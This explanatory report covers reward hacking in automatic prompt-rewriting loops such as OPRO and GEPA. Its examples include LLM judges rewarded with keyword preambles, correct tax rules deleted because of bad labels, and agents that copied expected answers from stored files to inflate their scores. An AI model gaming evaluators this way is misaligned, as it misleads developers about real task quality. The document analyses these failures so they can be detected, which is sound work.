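# Reward Hacking Through Prompt Rewriting, and How Information About the Reward Affects It

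## How automatic prompt rewriting works and what it is scored on

A prompt is the text that tells a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) or an image generator what to do. Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program, usually one that itself runs on a language model, to write prompts. The program proposes new wordings, tests the model with each one, scores the results and keeps the wordings that score best. Developers use it because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on a model's performance, and testing wordings by hand is slow. The score nearly always stands in for something harder to measure, so a new wording can raise the score without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

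*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from a commercial system that reviewed contract clauses and explained its findings. A second language model, called an "LLM judge", graded the explanations against ones that human reviewers had written. An optimiser then rewrote the system's prompt so that every explanation came inside a fixed preamble full of category terms that the judge weighted heavily. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Noise is unlikely to explain the rise, because re-running an unchanged test suite typically shifted the result by at most one case, or about 11 points in the smallest suite, which had nine cases.

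### The parts of the loop

Prompt optimisers vary, but most have the same six parts. OPRO ("Optimization by PROmpting"), which Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), is a simple example. One of its main tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

The **initial prompt** is the text the search starts from, often a single line. Yang and colleagues began one run with "Let's solve the problem", which led to correct answers on 60.5% of a training sample.

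The **rewriter** is a language model that receives standing instructions, called the meta-prompt, and some material about earlier attempts. It then generates candidate prompts, eight per round in OPRO.

The **target model** receives one candidate and one task input, here a maths problem, and returns an answer. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, so only the text around the problem changes. Yang and colleagues call this model the "scorer", which can be confusing because it writes the answers and does not mark them.

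The **evaluator** marks the answer using an answer key, a set of software tests or a grading rubric, and returns a number, sometimes with text. For GSM8K, the number was the share of answers that matched the key on a fixed set of about 260 problems, 3.5% of the 7,473 training problems.

The **history** stores each prompt with its score, and part of it is given to the rewriter. OPRO gives the rewriter the 20 highest-scoring prompts in ascending order of score, along with three sample problems and their answers.

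The last part is the **selection rule**, which uses the scores to choose which prompts to keep. OPRO keeps the highest-scoring ones. In Wahi's loop, a change to the prompt must first pass some mechanical checks and a review by another model. The loop then keeps the change if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall.

After six rounds, the GSM8K run had gone from 60.5% to 78.2%, with the prompt "Let's do the math!". At round 107 it reached "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the full test set, compared with 71.8% for the well-known handwritten prompt "Let's think step by step". A loop this simple selects prompts by score alone. That does little harm on GSM8K, where a correct number is nearly all anyone wants, but it matters much more when a judge grades prose.

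### The main families

Optimisers differ mostly in how they generate the next candidate prompt. In OPRO, the rewriter receives a list of earlier prompts and their scores but no advice on what to change, so it has to work from the pattern in that list.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2024) replaces the bare list with written criticism. One model call criticises the target model's output, a second explains how the prompt should change in response, and a third rewrites the prompt. The name alludes to gradients, the numerical signals used to determine which way to adjust a neural network's weights. A later paper, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), disputes the comparison.

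*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written reflection on the system's transcripts with an evolving pool of prompts, in which several lines of descent can survive at once.

An older approach trains the rewriter. *PRewrite* (Kong, Hombaiah et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to adjust the rewriter's weights so that high-scoring rewrites became more likely, without changing the target model. *TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli et al., 2026) builds on this approach, using LLM judges to grade both the target model's answer and the rewritten prompt.

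### One prompt for every input, or one rewrite per request

A prompt usually has two parts, an instruction ("Answer the question") and an input (the question). Kong and colleagues distinguish rewriting the instruction without regard to any particular input from rewriting it with the input taken into account. Rewriting it once, ahead of time, produces a persistent prompt, such as the system prompt a company places before every customer's message. Per-input rewriting happens separately for each request, before the target model receives it.

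Image generation is the standard case of per-input rewriting. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) describes a set-up in which a user types a request, a rewriter rewords it, a generator draws from the new wording, and a reward model scores the picture against the user's original request. If the picture were scored against the reworded request instead, the rewriter could earn a high score by changing the request into something easier to draw. Such a change in what a prompt asks for, rather than how it asks, is called semantic drift.

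A bad instruction does more damage in a persistent prompt because the system puts the same text in front of every input, so the target model's output depends on it every time. The basic loop doesn't check that text again once the search ends. The contract preamble padded every explanation because it was in the shared prompt, whereas it would have padded only one if the rewrite had applied to a single clause. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly notes that a misleading explanation in a one-off refinement may affect a single answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers.

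Persistence is also useful because people can read a stored prompt, compare versions and roll back changes. But they can't tell from reading a prompt what it will do. On the GSM8K test set, Yang and colleagues got 71.8% accuracy with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together". "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which roughly combines the two, got 49.4%.

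When per-input rewriting runs a fresh search for each request, the damage from a shortcut is limited to that request. But a rewriter trained in advance for one particular reward can repeat any shortcut it learned in training across many requests.

### Proxy reward, task quality and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that the loop maximises, which may be a judge's verdict, a test pass rate, or the output of a reward model (a model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer). Task quality is how well the output does what its designer or user wanted. In the notation of Wahi's second paper, adapted to prompts, *J*(*p*) is the average task quality of the outputs that prompt *p* produces, and *Ĵ*(*p*) is their average proxy reward. The optimiser searches for the prompt with the highest *Ĵ*, but the developer wants the one with the highest *J*. Nobody can measure *J* directly,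 so people estimate it from evidence independent of the proxy, such as expert review or tests that somebody else wrote.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the true objective has to get worse. *RubricArmor* (2026), following a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, uses the term when increasing the proxy, *Ĵ*, decreases the true objective, *J*. The contract example would not qualify, because precision did not change. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) requires only that a system improve the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts "rather than improving the intended outcome". This wider definition suits prompt rewriting better, because an empty instruction that wins the selection has already done some harm by taking the place of a useful one and leaving the developer believing that the system improved. Reward hacking in this wider sense means raising the proxy reward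 by exploiting its errors or omissions while task quality stays the same or falls.

Errors in the score make hacking possible only when they change the ranking. If a judge adds ten points to every output, then *Ĵ* = *J* + 10, and the same prompt is best by both measures. But a judge that prefers an explanation with a preamble to an equally good one without it does change the ranking. As Wahi points out, a procedure that keeps whatever scores well can exploit such a weakness without containing any description of it.

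Some rewrites are simply bad, and this has nothing to do with hacking. Savolainen and colleagues asked a small model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, to improve the instruction for a question-answering benchmark before they had given it any training in rewriting. Accuracy fell from 56.3% with the original instruction to 48.8%. Score and quality went down together here, so an ordinary selection rule would have thrown the rewrite out. (After training, the same model's rewrite reached 59.2%.)

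Chance overfitting looks more like hacking, because the score does go up. Any small sample has quirks, and with enough candidate prompts, a few will fit them by luck. Yang and colleagues often found training accuracy 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy, though the prompts still mostly beat handwritten ones on the test. Wahi describes a wider gap. A grading prompt that the loop had tuned on 15 code directories exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time on those 15, but 51.9% of the time on all 54. Wahi calls this reward hacking, but it seems closer to overfitting, because the problem was the small sample rather than a flaw in the measure. Part of the gap may also come from the reference ratings, since engineers rated only 15 of the directories and a calibrated model rated the other 39.

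In practice, detecting overfitting and detecting hacking require different checks. Testing on held-out cases, which the rewriter never receives, exposes overfitting even if the same evaluator marks them. It often misses hacking, because a judge that overrates a preamble on the training cases will probably overrate it on the held-out cases too, so the gain appears to generalise. Detecting hacking requires a different measure of the work, which in the contract example was precision at finding defects.

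### Reward context

Rewriters also differ in how much information they receive about how the evaluator scores, from almost none to nearly all of it. The literature has no settled name for this information, so this report calls it "reward context."

1. **Score only.** The rewriter gets a number and nothing else. PRewrite sits at about this level: its meta-prompt is generic, and the reward reaches the rewriter only through changes to its weights.
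2. **Scored history.** The rewriter receives earlier prompts with their scores, as in OPRO. When Yang and colleagues hid the scores and left the prompts in order, the search did worse. When they dropped the iterative search and drew 50 candidates at once, none beat the starting prompt.
3. **Reward description.** Somebody states in words what the reward measures. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* gives the example of a reward for consistency between text and image, which may call for instructions that stress accurate rendering of the objects and attributes in the request. A reward for human preference may favour other visual qualities.
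4. **Full rubric.** The rewriter has the grading criteria themselves, item by item, with any weights or thresholds.
5. **Case-by-case critiques.** The rewriter learns what went wrong on particular outputs. In GEPA these notes can include compiler errors, the rubric items that an output failed or, for a search task, the relevant documents that the system has yet to retrieve.
6. **Expected answers.** The rewriter receives the answers that the evaluator will count as correct. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces the instructions of one such optimiser, PE2, which set wrong predictions beside the true answers and ask why the prompt led to the errors.

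A real system can span several rungs. OPRO's meta-prompt covers the second, third and sixth because it contains the scored history, three problems with their correct answers, and a sentence explaining that an output counts as correct if it matches the given answer. Feedback can also look more informative than it is. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* includes a set-up in which a language model has to invent its criticism of the outputs without access to how the evaluator scored them, so its case-by-case critique carries no information about the reward.

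The material a rewriter receives can contain information about the task, the evaluator, or both. A correct answer to a maths problem is mostly information about the task, while a judge's tendency to favour certain vocabulary is information only about the judge. The contract system used critiques. One model received the failing cases with their verdicts and wrote a diagnosis, and another drafted the new prompt from that diagnosis. According to Wahi, the loop found the judge's sensitivity to keywords even though nothing in the record of earlier rewrites pointed to it.

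## How a rewriting loop selects instructions that only raise the score

The contract loop came to use the words its judge scored highly without any record that described them. GEPA, whose procedure Agrawal and colleagues set out line by line, shows how little this requires. Each step is simple, and none checks whether an instruction helps with the task.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA starts from a system with one or more short prompts, examples, an evaluator and a budget of test runs. It divides the examples into a feedback set, which the rewriter can read, and a validation set, which supplies only scores. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the feedback set had 150 examples and the validation set had 300. The loop then repeats five steps until the budget runs out.

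1. GEPA chooses a parent prompt from its pool. A prompt is eligible if it has the top score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on some. GEPA draws at random from the eligible prompts, with better odds for those that lead on more examples.
2. It runs the system with the parent prompt on three examples from the feedback set and collects the reasoning, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback.
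3. The rewriter reads this material and writes a new prompt. Its meta-prompt tells it to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", since the target model may not have that information later.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it unless the average score rises.
5. If the new prompt survives, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

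At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Misleading instructions enter the prompt at step 3. The rewriter works from only three examples, so it often guesses at why an attempt failed, and the meta-prompt encourages it to save specifics, some of which may concern the evaluator. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a run of GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with automatic checks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and acquired "lessons" for named benchmark tasks, including literal strings that the checker looks for in the output of a statistics program. A real run of the program prints those strings, but an instruction to look for them can also teach an agent what to print when the program hasn't run properly.

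Step 4 is a weak filter. Suppose the old and new prompts each have a 70% chance of passing any example, independently. The new prompt beats the old one on three examples about 33% of the time, although it is no better. If its true pass rate is only 60%, it still wins about 24% of the time. The real win rates are probably lower, because both prompts are tested on the same three examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones.

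The filter also scores whole prompts. If a rewrite contains one useful rule and one misleading one, and the useful rule raises the score more than the misleading one lowers it, both stay. Later rewrites start from that text, so the misleading rule remains until a rewriter happens to drop it. An instruction with no effect can last just as long because it doesn't lower the score.

Step 1, which keeps prompts that lead on only a few examples, also keeps a prompt whose only lead is on an example that the evaluator marks wrongly. That prompt is unlikely to win the final selection, which uses the average score, but its wording can reach the winner through its descendants. Agrawal and colleagues had a good reason to use this rule, because it gave an average gain of 12.4 points on four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, compared with 6.1 when the loop always built on the single best prompt.

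### Why the rewriter need not understand the flaw

A judge might give extra marks to any explanation containing the phrase "material breach". A rewriter proposes ten new prompts for ten unrelated reasons, and one of them tells the target model to use formal legal language because that seems professional. The target model starts using the phrase, the score goes up and the loop keeps the prompt. The next ten proposals build on that prompt, and those that make the language even more legalistic score higher still. After a few rounds, the prompt may explicitly require the phrase, although no component has ever represented the fact that the judge rewards it.

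*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such openings to the way evaluators compress many qualities into one number, so that quite different outputs can receive the same score. In its example, a flawed evaluator gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. A loop that compares only scores will not favour the proof. If the fabricated argument is easier to elicit, more of the candidate prompts will produce it, and optimisation will make a rare marking error common.

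Written feedback can lead the optimiser to the same prompt sooner, because a critique may reveal the judge's preference directly. That may have happened in the contract system, since Wahi also writes that the optimiser "observed" the judge's weighting of keywords.

### Lucky scores and biased judges

A prompt can also win by luck. Suppose eight rewrites are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and each is scored on 50 items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of eight independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 79% on average, nine points above its true pass rate, even though it is no better than the other seven.

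That figure assumes independent errors, but all eight prompts are usually scored on the same 50 items. An unusually hard set lowers all their scores, which favours none of them. If this shared error accounts for half of the variance, the expected overstatement in the winner's score falls to about 6.5 points.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) bases its model of keep-if-better loops on this effect. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen, while quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) estimates the multiplier as √(2 ln *k*) for *k* candidates. That approximation suits large *k*. For eight candidates it gives 2.04 instead of 1.42, which would put the illusory gain at 13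 points instead of nine.

In real runs, the loop's score can be much higher than the accuracy its prompts achieve on new items. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and compared the loop's score with accuracy on 600 held-out items. When the loop chose among prompts using only 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points too high. They found the same pattern in GEPA. On TREC, a question classification task, GEPA's validation score with 16 items rose by 38.8 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On Banking77, a set of customer queries to a bank, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

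Those GEPA runs gained about as much on held-out items with 16 validation items as with 256, so luck inflated the reported gains more than it harmed the prompts. This inflation matters most when the starting prompt is already good. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best program with 16 validation items, the reported gain was 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

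Researchers disagree about whether lucky acceptances also make prompts steadily worse. According to *PACE* (2026), which proposes a stricter acceptance test, false improvements compound with every round. Hu and Tang's data give some reason to expect this, since only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the prompt they would replace. Their early runs showed a decline on Banking77, but it did not recur in the runs whose design they had fixed in advance. In those runs, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6, with a standard error of 0.7. One possible reason is that a prompt with a lucky score is hard to beat on the same items, so bad rewrites are rejected along with good ones, though Hu and Tang did not isolate that mechanism.

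It helps somewhat to compare a gain with what luck alone would produce. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, using fixed scoring rules and no LLM judge. On HotpotQA, the best prompt gained 1.3 points in validation, less than the 2.6 that the luckiest of nine equally good prompts would typically gain, and its test score fell by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the gain of 6.0 points exceeded the 4.9 that luck would reach only one time in twenty, and test accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. But a large gain can still mislead. When a different optimiser, SkillOpt, was run with the model Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, its selection score rose by 15.6 points while the held-out score fell by 3.2.

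Scoring prompts on new items exposes luck because the luck is specific to particular items and runs. Scoring eight equally good prompts on 50 new items produces new errors, and the previous winner's score falls back to about 70% on average. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current prompts on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

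The test cases have to be ones the optimiser has not seen. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a small diagnostic on legal questions, in which an optimiser raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% on 64 test items it had not received. When the optimiser received the same items as feedback, accuracy on them reached 95.3%.

When the judge has a flaw, however, a larger test set can make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose one of the eight prompts adds a preamble that gets half of its wrong answers past the judge. Its true pass rate is still 70%, but the judge passes 85% of its answers. That prompt will probably win on 50 items. On 5,000 fresh items, the judge again passes about 85% of its answers, now with a standard error of half a percentage point, and the prompt is almost certain to win. The larger test set leaves less chance for a prompt without the preamble to win by luck.

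### The proxy gap and the distance from the starting behaviour

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi formalizes the systematic part of the problem in a way that covers prompts, weight training and selection among sampled answers. All three change a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for each input. A prompt and a fixed target model together define a policy π, and the starting prompt gives the base policy π₀.

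Let *R* be the task reward of a single output and *R̂* its proxy reward. Their expected values, *J*(π) and *Ĵ*(π), are the earlier *J* and *Ĵ* applied to policies. The proxy gap is the difference:

*g*(π) = *Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)

A positive gap means that the evaluator overrates the policy. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their gap has the opposite sign.) The gap is meaningful only if both rewards are on the same scale. The evaluator may also have overrated the starting prompt, so the change *g*(π) − *g*(π₀) is often more informative than the gap itself.

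The gap between the proxy and the task reward can widen even as the system improves, for example when the proxy rises by 40 points and the task reward by 20. Wahi uses a stricter signal of over-optimisation, which is that the proxy rises from one step to the next while the task reward falls.

To express how far a rewrite has moved the target model's behaviour, Wahi uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each output, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each output by how often the new policy produces it:

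*d*(π, π₀) = average over inputs of Σ π(*y*|*x*) ln[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

The divergence is zero when nothing has changed. It is about 0.02 for a coin that goes from 50% heads to 60% heads. If the new policy produces something that was impossible before, the divergence is infinite.

This distance limits how much the gap can change. Call *R̂* − *R* the evaluator's error on an output, and let *M* be the width of the range in which all the errors lie. Then:

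|*g*(π) − *g*(π₀)| ≤ *M* √(*d*(π, π₀) / 2)

The proof has two steps. First, moving probability between outputs can change the average error by at most *M* times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(*d*/2). For the coin, √(0.02/2) is 0.1, which matches the ten percentage points of probability that moved from tails to heads.

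The bound limits only the change in the gap, so any overrating of the starting prompt is added to that change. The task reward can still fall. The bound is also often loose, and once *d* reaches 2 it allows any change. Applying it requires an estimate of *d*, which is hard to get from a hosted model whose probabilities aren't available. The number of words that a rewrite changes is not a substitute for that estimate.

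### Five possible outputs

Wahi calculates every quantity exactly in an example with five possible outputs, *a* to *e*, and reports no new experiments on language models. The task reward favours *c*, which the base policy produces 16% of the time. Proxy A overrates *d* and *e*, which are rare and poor. Proxy B overrates *a*, which is worthless and already the most common output.

| Output | Starting probability | Task reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Probability after optimising A | Probability after optimising B |
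|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.027 | 0.919 |
| *b* | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| *c* | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.468 | 0.005 |
| *d* | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.278 | under 0.001 |
| *e* | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.108 | under 0.001 |

Multiplying the starting probabilities by the task rewards and adding them up gives a base task reward of 0.3085.

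A restricted family of policies with a single parameter, *t*, which ranges from −2 to 2, stands in for prompts. Each output has a fixed number *f* (−1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for *a* to *e*). The policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(*tf*), then rescales the five to sum to one. Raising *t* moves probability away from *a* and towards *e*, and lowering it does the reverse. Wahi does not claim that real prompts work this way. The family represents a method that can push behaviour only in certain directions and only so far.

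Under proxy A, the best setting is *t* = 2, which raises the proxy from 0.300 to 0.792. Although the proxy is flawed, optimising it also nearly doubles the task reward, from 0.3085 to 0.603, because raising *t* favours *c* before it favours the overrated outputs. This gain depends heavily on the limit on *t*, since with a limit of 4 the same formula would raise the proxy to 0.92 but bring the task reward back down to about 0.40.

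Under proxy B, the setting that scores highest is *t* = −2, which sends 92% of the probability to *a*. The proxy rises from 0.751 to 0.870, while the task reward falls from 0.3085 to 0.042. The dial has the same limits as before, but they no longer protect the task reward, because the evaluator misjudges behaviour that the policy started with.

The ruinous move under proxy B has a KL divergence of only about 0.44, compared with about 1.22 for the move under proxy A. The bound holds in both cases. It allows the gap to change by 0.78 under A, where the gap changes by 0.20, and by 0.44 under B, where it changes by 0.39. But the gap under B ends at 0.83 because it was already 0.44 before optimisation began.

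### Why a small change is not automatically safe

Wahi's three-output counterexample shows that distance alone cannot rank policies by risk. The base policy gives each output a probability of one third. All three outputs have a task reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. The gap between the expected proxy score and the expected task reward therefore equals the probability of the second output, which starts at one third.

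Suppose one method can either stay at the base or move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Moving gives a KL divergence of 0.280 and shrinks the gap to 0.15. A second method can either stay at the base or move to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267. Moving gives a divergence of only 0.013, about a twentieth as much, but increases the gap to 0.4. The first method can move farther from the base, yet it has the smaller worst-case gap because its only move is away from the evaluator's mistake. The example only concerns the gap, since the task reward is zero throughout and cannot fall.

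With real prompts, a small change in the text can also produce a large change in behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's score, so that the loop kept prompt additions that lowered accuracy. The additions were not allowed to contradict the task or remove anything needed to solve it. GEPA settled on a few pieces of trivia, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Adding these to the prompt reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a 2025 set of competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

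A reviewer who read that prompt would probably have called the trivia odd but harmless. The experiment was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary optimisation produces such text. But it shows that the same search will find damaging sentences just as readily when the score rewards them, and a faulty evaluator can reward them by accident.

### Prompt changes, best-of-n selection and weight training

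Best-of-*n* selection samples *n* answers without changing the prompt or the model, then returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return only answers the model would sometimes have produced anyway. Its KL divergence from the base model can't exceed ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a bound that Wahi takes from a 2025 paper by Beirami and colleagues. The limit is about 1.2 for eight samples and 3.6 for a hundred.

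A known limit on distance still allows large drops in task reward. In the five-output example under proxy A, best-of-*n* reaches its highest task reward, 0.680, at eight samples. By a hundred samples, the task reward has fallen to 0.29, below the starting value, because *d* and *e* now appear in nearly every batch and score higher than *c*. Under proxy B, just two samples cut the task reward from 0.3085 to 0.18.

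Training the weights can shift probability among outputs far more freely. Wahi's stand-in for weight training can reach any mixture of the five outputs, with a penalty on distance that weakens during optimisation. Under proxy A, its task reward climbs to 0.666 and then drops to 0.398. The restricted dial finishes higher, at 0.603, but only because of where each search stops. Wahi warns against using the endpoints to rank the methods.

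Weight training has one advantage in control, since developers can add a KL divergence penalty directly to the training objective. A cap on prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but it doesn't usefully limit how far any of them can shift behaviour. Edit limits can still be a practical safeguard, even though they restrict the prompt's text rather than its effect on behaviour.

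Weight training may also be able to reach worse exploits. If a training method can reproduce every behaviour that a family of prompts can produce, its largest possible gap must be at least as large as theirs. But a search through a larger space may never find the exploit. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the target model's weights, on six benchmarks. GRPO used 24,000 test runs on each, while GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 runs and finished ahead on five of the six test sets. If GEPA can quickly find what raises a well-designed score, it should also quickly find what raises a flawed one. However, in a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which Wahi cites, reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes.

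Developers often combine these methods, and their effects can multiply. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of answers and always gets the top score. With eight samples per question, best-of-*n* returns it about 8% of the time. If a rewritten prompt first raises its frequency to 10%, best-of-*n* returns it about 57% of the time. The bound for eight samples still holds, but it applies to the distance from the behaviour under the rewritten prompt, so it excludes the change the rewrite itself caused.

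## Misleading instructions and deleted rules observed in production

The contract preamble comes from Wahi's field study, which covers several months of running prompt optimisers on commercial work in 2026. In the same study, one rewrite deleted correct tax rules from a compliance prompt, and another replaced a whole grading rubric with a placeholder. In some early runs, agents also inflated their scores without rewriting a prompt, by copying the expected answers from stored files.

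### The ten suites

The study used ten sets of test cases, called suites. Nine covered contracts and compliance policies, and one covered the quality of code.

| Suites | Size | How the loop scored an output |
|---|---|---|
| Seven compliance suites | 9 to 19 cases each | Separate marks for the decision, the quoted passage and the explanation |
| Two commercial contract suites | 47 and 100 cases | An LLM judge checked free-form output against a written statement of what it should contain |
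| One code-quality suite | 54 code directories | Ratings from 1 to 5, compared with reference ratings |

Each compliance case was a contract clause. The system had to decide whether the clause broke a policy, quote the offending passage and explain its decision, as human reviewers had already done. Software checked the decision and the quotation, and an LLM judge compared the explanation with the reviewers'.

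In the code-quality suite, the target model was a judge that read a code directory and rated it. The loop rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The evaluator was a simple calculation of the distance between the two sets of ratings.

Wahi counts eleven kinds of evaluation failure, although the paper labels twelve. Most are measurement faults that no rewrite exploited. For example, the software passed a quoted passage only if at least half of all the different words in it and the reviewer's passage appeared in both. If the reviewer marked a passage with 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 15 that mattered, the overlap would be 37.5% and a correct answer would fail. This scoring error isn't reward hacking, but it would be reward hacking if the loop kept an instruction to quote longer passages only because they passed.

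The study's limits affect all of its cases. Wahi is the only author, and nobody else can reproduce the numbers because the systems run on private infrastructure. Every agent, judge and rewriter came from one proprietary family of models. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The failures came up during other work rather than in a systematic search, so they can't be used to estimate how often to expect failures in roughly fifty rounds of optimisation. For the harmful rewrites, the study has no controlled comparison in which the same loop ran with the flaw repaired.

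Some runs went well. In one, on the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is two extra cases, and an LLM judge graded both groups, so this is only modest evidence of a real improvement.

### Added text: the judge's preferred vocabulary

The judge that compared explanations sometimes failed correct ones because they lacked a standard phrase. In one case, both the agent and the human reviewer objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent objected because the contractor did not control whether the target was met, while the reviewer objected because such a target belonged in a different type of contract. Both objections are sensible, but the judge failed the agent's explanation.

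Because such a judge rewards wording, the preamble of category terms could raise the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving precision.

This is the clearest case of reward hacking in the study, because the added text served the judge and had no apparent use to a reader. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi also calls it evidence of exploitation. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because precision measures how often the clauses the agent flags are really defective, not how well the agent explains them. The study reports no direct test, in which human reviewers would rate the old and new explanations without knowing which was which.

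The judge's strictness also makes the scores harder to compare. If it had been failing sound explanations because they lacked a phrase, then the original 23.1% was too low, and part of the rise to 80.0% may come from sound explanations that now passed. The new score could then be more accurate than the old one. The rewrite would still be reward hacking in the wider sense, since the explanations themselves were no better.

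The figures also don't match the suite sizes in the study. Wahi doesn't name the suite or give the number of explanations, and no suite in the study is the right size to produce a pass rate of 23.1%. Three passes out of 13 would produce it, but no number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%. A single set would need at least 65 cases to give both percentages, and the largest compliance suite had 19. The figures may therefore pool several suites, or the number of graded explanations may have changed between the two measurements. Neither possibility is likely to account for the whole 57-point rise, but the exact size of the rise doesn't mean much.

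### Removed text: the tax rules

The tax case started with faulty reference labels. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in the attached data. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation. As a result, it labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked tax clauses required in its jurisdiction.

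The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct report as a mistake and removed the tax rules from the prompt. Without them, the agent would be more likely to miss the same omission in later contracts. Wahi writes that the agent did better on the metric and worse at the task, but gives no figures for either change.

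One bad label could outweigh a correct rule, because a small suite may have only one case that tests the rule. If that case is mislabelled in a suite of 17, removing the rule would raise the pass rate by one case, or 5.9 points. With a second, correctly labelled tax case, the rule could still be deleted, because removing it would gain one case and lose the other, and an unchanged pass rate is enough for the loop to keep the change. If nothing else changed, it would take two correctly labelled tax cases to block the deletion.

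Whether deleting the rules counts as reward hacking is debatable. It fits the definition, since the proxy reward apparently rose because of an error in it while task quality fell. But Wahi's later paper calls it a "capability regression" and uses "exploitation" only for the preamble. The two cases do differ, because the preamble served only to raise the judge's score, whereas anyone who trusted the tax label might reasonably have deleted the rules. The optimiser was acting on bad information about the task, so the fix belongs in the program that produced the labels.

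A controlled experiment gives some reason to doubt that wrong labels usually do this much damage. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* describes runs in which the optimiser received deliberately wrong answers to its training questions. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks were graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. The resulting prompts did not score significantly worse on the test questions than prompts optimised with correct answers. The paper's explanation is that the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers within the length limit, and rarely adds anything specific to one question.

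Accuracy fell only when the wrong answers also determined which prompts to keep, and then only in one version of the arithmetic task (p = 0.0238, against a threshold of 0.025). That result is borderline and comes from one of several exploratory tests. But each version that tested its prompts before keeping them had only five runs, which gave the main comparisons a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. The absence of other losses is therefore weak evidence of safety.

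The experiment's prompts also had no correct rules for the optimiser to delete, because each began as a single line, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question". The compliance prompt in the tax case contained detailed rules, and the wrong label conflicted directly with one set of them. Wrong labels therefore seem most dangerous when a prompt already contains specialised knowledge that few test cases cover.

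### Broken scoring software: the placeholder

In an early prototype of the code-quality loop, a rewrite replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a short bracketed placeholder. The placeholder looks like the shorthand that people and language models use to mean "this part stays the same", though Wahi doesn't explain how it arose.

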